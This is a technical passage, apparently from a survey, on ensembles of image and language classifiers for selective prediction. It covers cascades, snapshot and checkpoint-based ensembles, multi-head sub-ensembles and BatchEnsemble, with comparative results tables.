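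Abe and colleagues also matched the ensemble and the wide network on performance, not size. Dern and colleagues describe the wide network as four times as wide as a ResNet-18. The number of weights between two layers is proportional to the product of their widths, so the wide network would have about 16 times as many weights as one ResNet-18 and four times as many as the ensemble. Choosing between the two on a fixed budget requires a comparison at equal size or equal computation.

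In 2020, Lobacheva and colleagues compared a single wide network with an ensemble of narrower ones that had the same total number of weights. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of medium-sized VGGs had a lower loss than one wide VGG at every total they plotted. They saw the same effect with other combinations of architecture and dataset, and in accuracy as well as loss.

However, the benefit of ensembling depends on the size of the members. *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (2020) compared EfficientNets, a family of image networks numbered from B0 in order of increasing size. Two B3 networks were more accurate on ImageNet than one B4 and used fewer operations. But ensembles of B0 networks had a much worse trade-off between accuracy and computation than a single B1. Enlarging the network apparently helps more than ensembling when the network is small, but less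 when it is large.

Ensembles also have an advantage when training data are scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (pieces of words). With carefully tuned regularisation, larger single models kept improving, but the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43. For ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, it levelled off at 3.34, and three members were enough to beat the single-model limit. The gap between an ensemble's loss and the ensemble limit again shrank roughly as 1/M. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that a single network tends to learn only one of several useful features, whereas separately trained members happen to learn different ones, a possibility that the random-feature proof excludes.

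A recent answer to Abe and colleagues predicts when ensembles should win. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, start from an identity. An ensemble's loss is lower than its members' average by an amount they call the spread, which depends on how much the members disagree. The ensemble therefore beats a larger model if

$$\text{spread} > \text{average loss of members} - \text{loss of larger model}$$

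Both sides shrink as the members grow, but the spread shrinks more slowly. Suppose the right side falls as N^−0.3 and the spread as N^−0.15, where N is the number of parameters per member. These exponents are within the ranges that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated. Making the members a hundred times as large would then cut the right side to a quarter and the spread to half, which would double the ratio of the spread to the right side. Beyond some size, the ensemble should perform better.

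Most of the ensembles tested had not reached that size. With equal parameters or training computation, most ensembles of two or three models still had a higher loss than the single larger model, although the gap generally narrowed with scale. Some ensembles had a lower loss than the larger model on specialised text such as chess games and chemical formulas, where the spread can be several times higher. The prediction also assumes that the two trends continue beyond the models measured.

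Hofman and colleagues suggest deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) for someone who can run only one network of ordinary size. It uses one slightly modified network, trained once. On ImageNet, however, its AURC was hardly better than an ordinary network's.

### Running the next member only when needed

An ensemble does not have to run all its members on every input. In a cascade, members run in order and stop early on easy inputs. With two members, the usual rule is:

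1. Run the first member.
2. If its confidence is above an exit threshold, return its answer.
3. Otherwise run the second member, average the two sets of probabilities and return the class with the highest average.

A longer cascade repeats the check after each member. If each network needs C operations and a share q of inputs goes on to the second, a two-network cascade uses an average of C(1 + q) operations per input. If it passes on 30% of its inputs, it uses 1.3C operations on average, compared with 2C for the full ensemble. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) found that cascades could match or exceed the accuracy of leading networks with far less computation, and that they also reduced delays on real devices.

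The rule works well for accuracy because a second network is most likely to change the answer when the first has low confidence. If the first network gives its top two classes probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, the second can change the answer by slightly favoring the runner-up. If the first gives its top class 0.99, the second would have to give another class about as high a probability to change the answer.

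When an ensemble can reject inputs, the key decision is whether to accept an answer, and many uncertain inputs have no chance of acceptance. Suppose an ensemble of two networks accepts predictions with an averaged confidence of at least 0.80, and the first network's highest probability for some input is 0.30. Even if the second network gave a class a probability of 1, the average would be at most 0.65, and the ensemble would reject the input. In general, the average can reach a threshold θ only if the first network gives some class a probability of at least 2θ − 1. At θ = 0.80, the second network cannot change the rejection of any input whose highest probability from the first is below 0.60, yet the usual rule sends these inputs to the second network first.

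Xia and Bouganis demonstrated the problem with two EfficientNet-B2 networks on ImageNet. As they passed more of the uncertain images to the second network, accuracy over all images rose quickly, but coverage at a selective risk of 5% barely changed until the cascade started passing on images near the accept-reject threshold. Coverage then jumped. The first network accepts about 60% of images at that risk, so the usual rule runs the second network on roughly 40% of all images before it reaches any near the threshold.

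### Passing on only borderline inputs

Their alternative is to run the second member only inside a window around the accept-reject threshold. Setting it up takes four steps:

1. On held-out data, find the confidence threshold at which the first network meets the target, such as 5% selective risk or 80% coverage.
2. Draw a window around this threshold that contains a chosen share of the data, such as ten percentiles on each side.
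3. For an input outside the window, keep the first network's answer and confidence. For an input inside it, run the second network and use the averaged probabilities.
4. Choose a new accept-reject threshold on the held-out data from the resulting mixture of scores.

Suppose the first network would accept the 600 most confident of 1,000 images. A window of ten percentiles on each side covers ranks 501 to 700, and the second network runs only on these 200 images. It can help by moving a doubtful answer below the threshold or by correcting the class of an answer near the threshold. Step 4 needs a new threshold because averaging tends to lower confidence. With the old threshold, images inside the window would be at a disadvantage against those that kept the first network's score.

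The saving is easy to work out. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, and a common measure of cost is the number of these multiply-accumulate operations. One EfficientNet-B2 needs 1.03 billion per image and two need 2.05 billion. When a fifth of the images go to the second network, the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2.05 \times (1 + 0.2) = 1.23 \text{ billion}$$

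Xia and Bouganis's cascade uses 20% more compute than one network and 40% less than two. Near 5% risk, it achieved the same coverage as the full ensemble. To include the same borderline images, the usual rule would have to send the bottom half of the ranking to the second network, which would take about 1.54 billion operations.

They repeated the comparison with five sizes of EfficientNet and five of MobileNet-V2, an image network designed for phones. Full ensembles of two networks were slightly worse than a single larger network when computation was low, and could be better when it was high. At every level of computation, the cascades gave better selective prediction than enlarging a single network. A cascade of two B2 networks had about the same coverage at 5% risk as a single B4, while using less than 30% of the operations.

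Fewer operations do not always mean faster answers, so they also timed the method on real hardware. These are their results for ResNet-50, with batches of 256 images on a graphics processor and single images on an ordinary one:

| | One network | Two networks | Window cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 5% risk | 54.2% | 57.5% | 57.0% |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 12.9% | 11.7% | 11.9% |
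| Operations per image | 4.09 billion | 8.18 billion | 4.91 billion |
| Images per second, graphics processor | 826 | 439 | 687 |
| Average delay, ordinary processor | 39.7 ms | 84.2 ms | 50.6 ms |

The cascade kept about 85% of the ensemble's gain in coverage, while the average delay rose by 27% instead of doubling. Most images need only one network and take about 40 milliseconds, but borderline images need both and take about 84. Running both networks in parallel may be better for a system with a strict time limit. It could process every image in little more than the time of one network, but would take twice the computation of one network.

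The window suits only one operating point. Away from it, the scores come from the first network alone, and the risk-coverage curve matches that of a single network. AURC is a poor measure of such a cascade because it averages over all coverages. The two targets in the table lie at different points on the curve, so each needs its own window. If a radiologist who could review one scan in five now has time for two in five, the hospital has to set the window and the threshold again.

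Setting a window for a target risk requires labelled data that the networks did not train on. Xia and Bouganis held out 50,000 ImageNet images for this purpose. If a clinic had 500 labelled scans and accepted 300 of them at 5% risk, its threshold would depend on only 15 errors. A wider window gives some protection against a misplaced threshold but requires more computation.

Unfamiliar inputs can also slow a cascade. If half of the inputs come from unknown classes and 60% of those fall inside a window meant for 20% of the data, the second network runs on 40% of all inputs. Xia and Bouganis saw a similar slowdown when they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, because unknown images tend to score near that threshold. Recalculating the percentiles on incoming data restored the savings. The recalculation uses only the distribution of scores, so it needs no labels, but it also cannot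 show whether the selective risk is still on target.

Cascades of this kind don't reduce training or storage. All the members must be trained and stored before the first prediction, and a device must either keep them all in memory or take time to load the next one.

### Other rules for stopping and choosing members

Some single networks have outputs at several depths, so they can answer easy inputs without running the remaining layers. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) gives each layer two thresholds. The network answers if its confidence reaches the exit threshold, and sends the input to an expert if a separate deferral score reaches the deferral threshold. Only inputs that meet neither condition continue to the next layer. Like the window rule, this avoids further computation on inputs the system will reject. Xia and Bouganis also applied their own rule to a network with several outputs,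 where it again beat the usual single threshold.

*SQUAD* (Gambella, Pittorino and colleagues, 2026) collects predictions from an ensemble of networks with early outputs, starting with the outputs that need the least computation, and stops when agreement among the predictions is statistically significant. It cut delay by up to 70.6% compared with ensembles that always run in full, while keeping good accuracy. Agreement is a better reason to stop computing than to accept an answer, because the networks can all choose the same class while each is unsure of it.

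Ensembles can also use less computation on sensor data, because consecutive readings are similar. Lee and colleagues found that a network that misclassifies one short stretch of motion data is much more likely than usual to misclassify the next. Their method, MetaSE, therefore keeps three of ten trained networks active from one stretch to the next. A small extra model for each active network predicts whether its latest answer is reliable, based on the network's confidence, internal features, recent stability and agreement with the other two. If the answer is rejected, MetaSE uses a precomputed table to find the inactive network that most often corrects that kind of mistake, and replaces the active network with it.

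MetaSE's accuracy averaged 89.4% over the 16 combinations of dataset and architecture, compared with 88.9% for all ten networks together and 87.8% for three fixed ones. On the Raspberry Pi, it took 25.5 milliseconds, compared with 68.5 for the full ensemble. MetaSE's checks reject ensemble members, not predictions, so the system still answers every time. The checks also missed many failures, and perfect detection of unreliable members would have raised accuracy by another 2.8 points on average. Lee and colleagues expect the signals to become less informative when the data shift.

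## Members collected from a single training run

Training normally keeps only a network's final weights and discards the earlier versions. Several methods save some of these versions, called checkpoints, and use them as ensemble members in place of separately trained networks. Training the whole ensemble then takes about as much compute as training one network.

### Snapshot ensembles

Checkpoints from ordinary training make poor ensemble members, because the early ones are inaccurate and the late ones barely differ. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, get around this by changing the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The usual schedule starts with a high rate and lowers it until the network settles into a region of low loss. A snapshot ensemble does this M times in one run. For a run of T steps with a starting rate of α₀, the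 rate at step t is

$$\alpha(t) = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(t-1,\lceil T/M\rceil)}{\lceil T/M\rceil}\right)+1\right)$$

Within each cycle of T/M steps, the cosine falls from 1 to −1, so the learning rate falls from α₀ to almost zero. Suppose α₀ is 0.2 and a cycle lasts 40 epochs (passes through the training data). The rate is 0.1 after 20 epochs, 0.03 after 30 and close to zero after 40. By then the weights have settled, and the method saves a copy. The rate then jumps back to 0.2, and the larger steps push the weights out of their current region. The loss rises for a while, then falls again as the weights settle, usually in a different region. Training continues from the existing weights, so each cycle benefits from the ones before it.

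The method predicts by averaging the class probabilities of the last m copies, which tend to be the most accurate. Using fewer copies saves computation.

Huang and colleagues divided a single run of 200 epochs into five cycles of 40 and got one member from each cycle, whereas training five ordinary networks for 200 epochs each takes 1,000 epochs. For DenseNets, another family of image networks, they used six cycles of 50 epochs. They compared the result with two other methods that used the same number of epochs. One saved copies at regular intervals during ordinary training, and the other started every cycle from new random weights, which amounts to a deep ensemble of briefly trained members.

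| Error rate on CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | Wide-ResNet-32 | DenseNet-40 | DenseNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 28.0% | 23.6% | 24.4% | 19.3% |
| Copies from ordinary training | 27.0% | 22.8% | 24.6% | 19.3% |
| New random weights every cycle | 24.5% | 21.4% | 22.5% | 18.4% |
| Snapshot ensemble, α₀ = 0.2 | 24.2% | 21.6% | 21.9% | 17.4% |

Copies saved during ordinary training helped little or not at all, so the learning-rate restarts are essential. Continuing from the previous weights mattered most for DenseNet-100, which is hard to train from scratch in 50 epochs. For the first two architectures, several short independent runs did about as well as snapshots.

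With a fixed training budget, adding cycles makes each one shorter. For DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100, the error rate was 22.9% with two cycles, 21.9% with six or eight, and 22.2% with ten. On ImageNet, two cycles of 45 epochs lowered the error rate from 24.0% to 23.3%, but three cycles of 30 epochs brought almost no gain. Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary DenseNet-40 networks for the full 300 epochs each, and found that a snapshot ensemble was about as accurate as an ensemble of two such networks.

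### Fast geometric ensembling

*Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling* (2023) explains that a simple curved path of low training error can connect two trained networks in separate basins of the loss landscape, even though a straight line between them usually crosses high loss. This suggests that useful ensemble members may lie a short distance from a trained network, with no high-loss barrier in between.

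*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) used this idea in fast geometric ensembling, which trains one network most of the way, then runs very short cycles and saves one copy from each. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) tested a version on residual networks. Its first stage takes 160 epochs, after which the learning rate falls from 0.05 to 0.0005 and rises again every four epochs. Five members take 160 + 5 × 4 = 180 epochs. Each further member takes only four more, compared with 40 for a snapshot, but the copies stay closer together.

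Benton, Maddox and colleagues extended the paths to simplexes (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts) in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021). Starting from a trained network, they can find a simplex with low loss throughout in only a few more epochs and draw members from anywhere inside it. They report better accuracy, calibration and robustness to shift than deep ensembles.

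### The deep ensemble equivalent

Ten snapshots are not worth ten independent networks. To measure how many they are worth, Ashukha and colleagues introduced the deep ensemble equivalent (DEE), which is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that performs at least as well:

$$\text{DEE}(k) = \min\{\,l \ge 1 : \text{CLL}_{\text{deep}}(l) \ge \text{CLL}_{\text{method}}(k)\,\}$$

Here k is the number of members in the method being compared with deep ensembles, and CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct class after temperature scaling. Without scaling, the comparison could reflect a badly chosen temperature rather than the quality of the members. Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half at random, fitted the temperature on each half and measured performance on the other, then averaged the results over five such splits. They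 interpolated linearly between the results for whole numbers of networks, so a method that scores halfway between deep ensembles of two and three networks has a DEE of 2.5.

This required many real deep ensembles for reference, so they trained 1,024 networks on the CIFAR datasets (128 for each of four architectures on each dataset) and another 50 on ImageNet.

| DEE | 10 snapshots | 100 snapshots | 10 fast geometric members | 100 fast geometric members |
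|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 4.7 | 33.8 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 5.4 | 26.8 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 32.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

Snapshot ensembles and fast geometric ensembles both did far better than Monte Carlo dropout, whose DEE with VGG16 was only 1.1 even after 100 predictions. Snapshot ensembles kept improving as members were added, probably because the restarts reach new basins, while fast geometric ensembles gained little after the first ten. On ImageNet, however, snapshot ensembles also levelled off quickly, and Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate schedule was unsuitable.

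Small snapshot ensembles did poorly on the deeper networks. Five snapshots of ResNet-110 had an error rate of 4.85% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than the 4.69% of one network trained for 300 epochs. Each snapshot had only 40 epochs of training since the last restart, and a single snapshot misclassified 8.4% of images.

The training saved also varies widely. Ten snapshots of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 took 400 epochs and matched a deep ensemble of 4.7 networks, which would have taken 4.7 × 400 = 1,880 epochs. But 100 snapshots of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 took 4,000 epochs and matched a deep ensemble of 6.2 networks, which would have taken only 1,860. Ashukha and colleagues found that, on average across the CIFAR experiments, methods based on a single run needed between a fifth and a half as many training epochs as an equally good deep ensemble. They warn that a poor choice of cycle length or learning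 rate can eliminate this saving.

The later studies *Interpretable Diversity Analysis* (2023) and *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* also note that early snapshots are less accurate and late ones more correlated. The first compares low-compute ensembles of a wide residual network on an equal training budget. Five snapshots reached 82.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while Prune and Tune, which removes different weights from copies of a trained network and briefly retrains each copy, reached 82.7%.

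DEE is only a rough guide to how well a method rejects errors. It is computed from calibrated log-likelihood, which had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, so a method can have a high DEE mainly because it makes fewer errors. Measuring how well an ensemble of checkpoints ranks errors requires a different test.

### Averaged early stopping

Snapshot ensembles use only weights that have converged, but weights from earlier in training can also help with rejection. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv found that a network's ranking of its most confident predictions deteriorates late in training. In a 250-epoch run on CIFAR-100, the network classified the most confident 1% of images correctly by about epoch 25, and its confidence in them levelled off around epoch 80. But its ranking of the 5,000 least confident images kept improving until the end. Geifman and colleagues suggest that once a network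 has learned the easy inputs, training concentrates on the hard ones and disturbs its confidence in the easy ones.

The best checkpoint for ranking therefore depends on the input. Their more elaborate method, pointwise early stopping, uses labelled held-out data to choose one:

1. Take the least confident third of the held-out inputs.
2. Find the checkpoint whose confidence gives the lowest E-AURC on this group.
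3. Remove the group and repeat with the remaining inputs.

A new input belongs to the lowest group whose confidence limit is at or above the input's confidence, and that group's checkpoint provides its score. All inputs in a higher group rank above those in a lower one. On CIFAR-100, the method lowered the E-AURC of maximum softmax probability by 18%, but it requires extra labels and a search through all the checkpoints.

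Averaged early stopping is a simpler approximation that needs no labels. It saves k checkpoints at equal intervals over the last 60% of training. The final network chooses the class ŷ, and the score is the average probability that the checkpoints give to this class:

$$\kappa(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(\hat y \mid x)$$

Suppose the final network assigns a probability of 0.99 to its answer for each of two photographs. At four checkpoints, including the last, the probabilities of those answers are 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99 for the first photograph, and 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.99 for the second. The average scores are 0.99 and 0.76, so the classifier rejects the second photograph sooner. The method changes only the order in which photographs are rejected, so both answers stay the same.

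Geifman and colleagues compared checkpoint averaging with a deep ensemble of five networks. They also combined the two by averaging the confidence of all five networks over their checkpoints. The table shows E-AURC multiplied by 1,000, with k = 30.

| | One network | One network, averaged early stopping | Deep ensemble of five | Ensemble with averaged early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.78 | 4.49 | 3.74 | 3.50 |
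| CIFAR-100 | 50.97 | 39.90 | 34.73 | 30.72 |
| SVHN | 4.24 | 3.77 | 3.69 | 3.55 |
| ImageNet | 99.68 | 96.09 | 90.95 | 88.84 |

Checkpoints from one training run achieved 85% of the ensemble's improvement on SVHN and 68% on CIFAR-100, but only 41% on ImageNet and 28% on CIFAR-10. Combining the two methods worked better than the ensemble alone, which suggests that checkpoints contain some information about errors that separately trained final networks lack.

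The method also works with other scores, such as one that measures how close an input's internal features are to those of training examples. On CIFAR-100, averaging this score over checkpoints lowered its E-AURC from 45.56 to 35.53, almost as low as the deep ensemble's. Using ten checkpoints sometimes made the ranking slightly worse, but using 30 improved it in every experiment.

### Labels that change during training

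*Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) uses only the predicted labels, not the probabilities. Late in training, the network's predictions on most training examples have stopped changing. If its prediction on a new input changes at that stage, the input behaves unlike the examples the network has learned, which is a reason to distrust the prediction.

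Let $a_t$ be 1 if checkpoint t predicts a different class from the final network, and 0 if it predicts the same one. The simplest score uses only the time of the last disagreement, but this can vary a lot between training runs. Rabanser and colleagues therefore prefer an average over all disagreements:

$$s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_t v_t a_t}{\sum_t a_t}, \qquad v_t = 1-t^{0.05}$$

Here t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, so late disagreements have low values. The classifier accepts an input if its score is above a threshold or if there were no disagreements.

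An average has the drawback that it ignores how many disagreements there were. Suppose there are ten checkpoints. On input C, only the ninth disagrees with the final answer, while on input D, the first nine all disagree. The score is 0.005 for C and 0.043 for D, so the classifier would reject C first even though its label was much more stable. In his 2025 thesis, Rabanser uses a weighted sum instead:

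$$g(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{k} a_t$$

T is now the number of checkpoints, and the classifier rejects the inputs with the highest sums. With k = 2, C scores 0.81 and D scores 2.85, which reverses their order. Values of k from 1 to 3 worked best.

Even the 2022 version clearly improved on maximum softmax probability. With a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, it accepted 86.4% of images at an error rate of 1%, compared with 79.1% for maximum softmax probability. Self-adaptive training did almost as well, at 86.1%, but it changes how the network trains. The label-change score works with any network that has saved checkpoints.

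The thesis compares the newer score with deep ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks. Food101 contains photographs of 101 kinds of dishes.

| Accuracy at 80% coverage | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Food101 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 98.1% | 82.1% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| Label changes in one run | 98.4% | 84.6% | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 98.7% | 84.7% | 90.3% | 88.7% |
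| Ensemble and label changes | 98.8% | 85.0% | 91.3% | 89.7% |

On these datasets, a single run came close to the ensemble, and on Stanford Cars it did slightly better. But at 10% coverage, the ensemble led on Stanford Cars, 99.5% to 98.5%. The method in the last row averages the label-change scores of the ten networks. It had the highest accuracy on all four datasets at 80% coverage, and its largest gains over the plain ensemble were one point each on Food101 and Stanford Cars.

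Rabanser matched the methods' accuracy at full coverage, so on CIFAR-100, for example, they all start from 75.1%. This isolates how well each method ranks its predictions, but it removes one of the main benefits of a deep ensemble, its higher accuracy. The label-change score doesn't change the final network's answers, so it has no such benefit to lose, and the gap between the two methods in practice is probably larger than the table shows.

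For regression, the score replaces $a_t$ with the distance between each checkpoint's prediction and the final checkpoint's. On three small datasets, including California house prices and concrete strength, it performed about as well as a deep ensemble, and better at low coverage.

The method fails when a network settles early on a wrong answer, because every later checkpoint repeats the mistake. It also detects errors less well if the learning rate falls so quickly that the checkpoints are nearly identical. Checkpoints from one ordinary run mostly lie in a single basin of the loss, which may be why adding separately trained networks still helps.

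Using a single run has an advantage when the training data are private. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person's record from a trained model, usually by adding noise during training. Each additional network trained on the same records adds to what can be learned, so the members of a deep ensemble need more noise to stay within the same limit. Checkpoints from a single run avoid this because they require no further access to the data. Rabanser found the label-change method the most competitive under differential privacy, especially at strict limits.

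### Storage and prediction cost

All these methods save training computation, but a classifier must still store every copy and run it on every input.

| | Full training runs | Stored copies | Network runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Snapshot ensemble of five | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Averaged early stopping, k = 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Label changes, 10 checkpoints | 1 | 10 | 10 |
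| Deep ensemble of five with averaged early stopping, k = 30 | 5 | 150 | 150 |

Saving every possible checkpoint is unnecessary. Rabanser saved one after every 50 batches of 128 images, or more than 1,500 over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. Ten checkpoints were enough to match the best results when rejecting up to about a third or half of the inputs, but lower coverage required 25 to 50.

Snapshots from a single run can also perform worse than the same number of independently trained networks. Ten snapshots of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 performed only as well as 4.7 independent networks, so matching a deep ensemble took about twice the storage and twice the computation per prediction. Ashukha and colleagues found that single-run methods needed up to 25 times as much computation per prediction as an equally good deep ensemble. A cascade could reduce this computation, but not the storage.

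Whether averaged early stopping saves computation overall depends on how many inputs the classifier will process. A training step on one image takes roughly three times the computation of a prediction, so 250 epochs on 50,000 images take about as much computation as 37.5 million predictions. A deep ensemble of five needs four more such runs than averaged early stopping, which is equivalent to 150 million predictions. But averaged early stopping with 30 checkpoints runs 25 more networks on every input, so the saving is gone after 6 million inputs. A hospital that classifies 200 scans a day would take over 80 years to reach that number, while a photo service could reach it in a day.

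A snapshot ensemble can reduce waiting time by less than it reduces computation, because its cycles must run one after another, while the members of a deep ensemble can train in parallel.

Ashukha and colleagues tested test-time augmentation, an alternative that also saves storage. It keeps only the final network, runs it on several randomly cropped or flipped versions of an image, and averages the predictions. On ImageNet, after temperature scaling, it came close to a deep ensemble that used the same number of network runs. The gain was modest on CIFAR, whose images are too small to allow much variation. With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, averaging predictions over 100 versions of each image lowered cross-entropy from 0.85 to 0.78, while 100 independent networks lowered it to 0.59.

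## Fitting an ensemble into one network

A single network can hold all the members of an ensemble, which then share weights or divide the network's capacity between them. This needs less storage than separate networks, and sometimes less computation, but it also makes the members more alike.

### Several heads on one trunk

Members of a multi-head ensemble share the most. One trunk turns the input into features, and M heads each turn these features into class probabilities. The early layers of image networks learn simple features that vary little from one network to the next, so training them M times seems wasteful. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) tested how much of the network the members can share. Their TreeNets share the first layers and then split into branches, which train together. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for TreeNets with five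 branches, based on a network similar to AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones.

| Shared convolutional layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary ensemble) | 59.5% |
| 1 | 59.6% |
| 2 | 59.3% |
| 3 | 58.4% |
| 4 | 57.7% |
| 5 | 55.3% |
| Single network | 56.8% |

Sharing one or two layers barely reduced accuracy, but with all five shared, the ensemble was less accurate than one ordinary network. The number of shared layers mattered much less for a second architecture, Network in Network. Four branches reached about 65.5% accuracy wherever they split, compared with 64.1% for four separate networks and 58.9% for one. Each branch was 2 to 3 points more accurate than a separately trained network, so part of this gain came from better members. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues suggest that the shared layers learn better because every branch contributes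 to their training.

Branches that train together each need their own loss, rather than a single loss on their average prediction. Four small networks on CIFAR-10 reached 80.7% accuracy with separate losses, but only 77.1%, the same as a single network, when trained on the loss of their averaged probabilities. On the AlexNet-like architecture, accuracy fell from 59.9% to 49.8%. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues attribute these drops to a lack of diversity.

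Valdenegro-Toro (2019), in *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification*, proposed a version that trains the parts one after another:

1. Train one complete network.
2. Freeze the weights of its trunk.
3. Attach a new head with random starting weights and train only that head, on the whole training set. Repeat until there are M heads.
4. At prediction time, run the trunk once, run every head on its features and average the probabilities.

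If the trunk accounts for a share t of a network's computation, a sub-ensemble needs less computation than a deep ensemble by a factor of

$$\frac{M}{t + M(1-t)}$$

For t = 0.9 and five members, the saving is 3.6 times. Adding members increases it, but never above 1/(1 − t), which is 10 here. Valdenegro-Toro measured savings of 1.5 to 2.5 times with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The saving reached 15 times with a VGG-like network on SVHN and the smallest heads, but errors increased as the heads got smaller. A bad trunk affects every head, and over ten runs the sub-ensemble's error closely followed that of the network that supplied the trunk.

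The SVHN classifiers were also tested on detecting CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar, using predictive entropy. With five members, AUROC was 95.7% for the sub-ensemble and 98.6% for the deep ensemble. With 15, it was 97.3% and 99.6%. These gaps only roughly measure the difference between the methods. With one member the two methods are identical, yet their AUROCs were 65.5% and 78.7%, so the underlying networks must have differed considerably.

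### Why heads tend to agree

If a head is a single layer with a penalty on large weights, cross-entropy training on fixed features has only one best solution, so heads with different random starts move toward the same weights. Heads with several layers can reach different solutions, but they still depend on the same features. If the trunk detects rulers in lesion photographs but does not capture skin texture, no head can use the texture.

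Training the trunk and heads together does not solve this. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) trained a network with three heads on a shared trunk. The heads made nearly identical predictions on all test images and settled in the same basin of the loss. This fits Hofman and colleagues' finding that disagreement within a SubEnsemble could not detect unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10.

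Some later methods deliberately make the heads differ. *Multi-Loss Sub-Ensembles for Accurate Classification with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) trains each head with a different loss function, and Gillis and Trappenberg list a 2024 method that pushes the heads' outputs away from each other. These methods can increase disagreement between the heads, but they cannot recover information that a frozen trunk has discarded.

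### BatchEnsemble

The members of a BatchEnsemble can differ from the first layer onward, because each one rescales the shared weights W of every layer with its own vectors r and s. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, use a rank-one scaling, with one factor per input and one per output. The weight from input i to output j is then $W_{ij}r_i s_j$, and output j before the activation function is

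$$\sum_i W_{ij}\,r_i s_j\,x_i = s_j\sum_i W_{ij}\,(r_i x_i)$$

In vector form, for member m,

$$W_m^{\top}x = \big(W^{\top}(x\circ r_m)\big)\circ s_m$$

The network can therefore scale the inputs by r, multiply them by the shared matrix and scale the outputs by s without building a member's weight matrix.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1,000,000 weights, so four separate networks need 4,000,000. BatchEnsemble stores one shared matrix and 2,000 extra numbers for each member, for a total of 1,008,000. It may not reduce computation, because the scaled inputs differ between members and the layer still needs four matrix multiplications per input.

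A processor can do these multiplications at the same time if it has spare capacity, which probably explains why measured speeds vary so much. Wen and colleagues report that four members ran three times as fast as four separate networks. In *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, eight members of a tiny network took only about 50% longer than one network. But in Havasi and colleagues' test with a large WideResNet, four members took 2.55 milliseconds per image, about as long as four separate networks (2.54) and four times as long as one (0.63).

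The rank-one form also limits how members can differ. Each member scales the ratio between its weights from inputs a and b by $r_a/r_b$, and this factor is the same for every output. A separately trained network could raise the ratio for one output and lower it for another.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, prove that the weights BatchEnsemble can reach make up a vanishingly small part (measure zero) of those a deep ensemble can reach. This result alone is weak evidence of a problem, because it holds for any smooth scheme with fewer free parameters. Experiments are needed to determine whether the members make different predictions.

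### Conflicting results for BatchEnsemble

Wen and colleagues tested ensembles of four on a ResNet-32 with four times the usual number of filters.

| | Single network | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 78.3% | 80.3% | 81.0% |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | 3.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-100 | 9.3% | 8.9% | 6.8% |

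BatchEnsemble achieved 64% of the deep ensemble's gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100. However, it trained for 375 epochs, compared with 250 for the single network, because each member was trained on only a quarter of every batch. Its members disagreed less often than separate networks when trained on all of CIFAR-10, and about equally often when trained on half of it or less.

Zamyatin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller network, a ResNet-18 trained for 75 epochs. They used four members and five random seeds, and measured the disagreement score directly. The shifted images were CIFAR-10 photographs at the strongest corruption level, and the unfamiliar images were house numbers from SVHN.

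| | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Disagreement score, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
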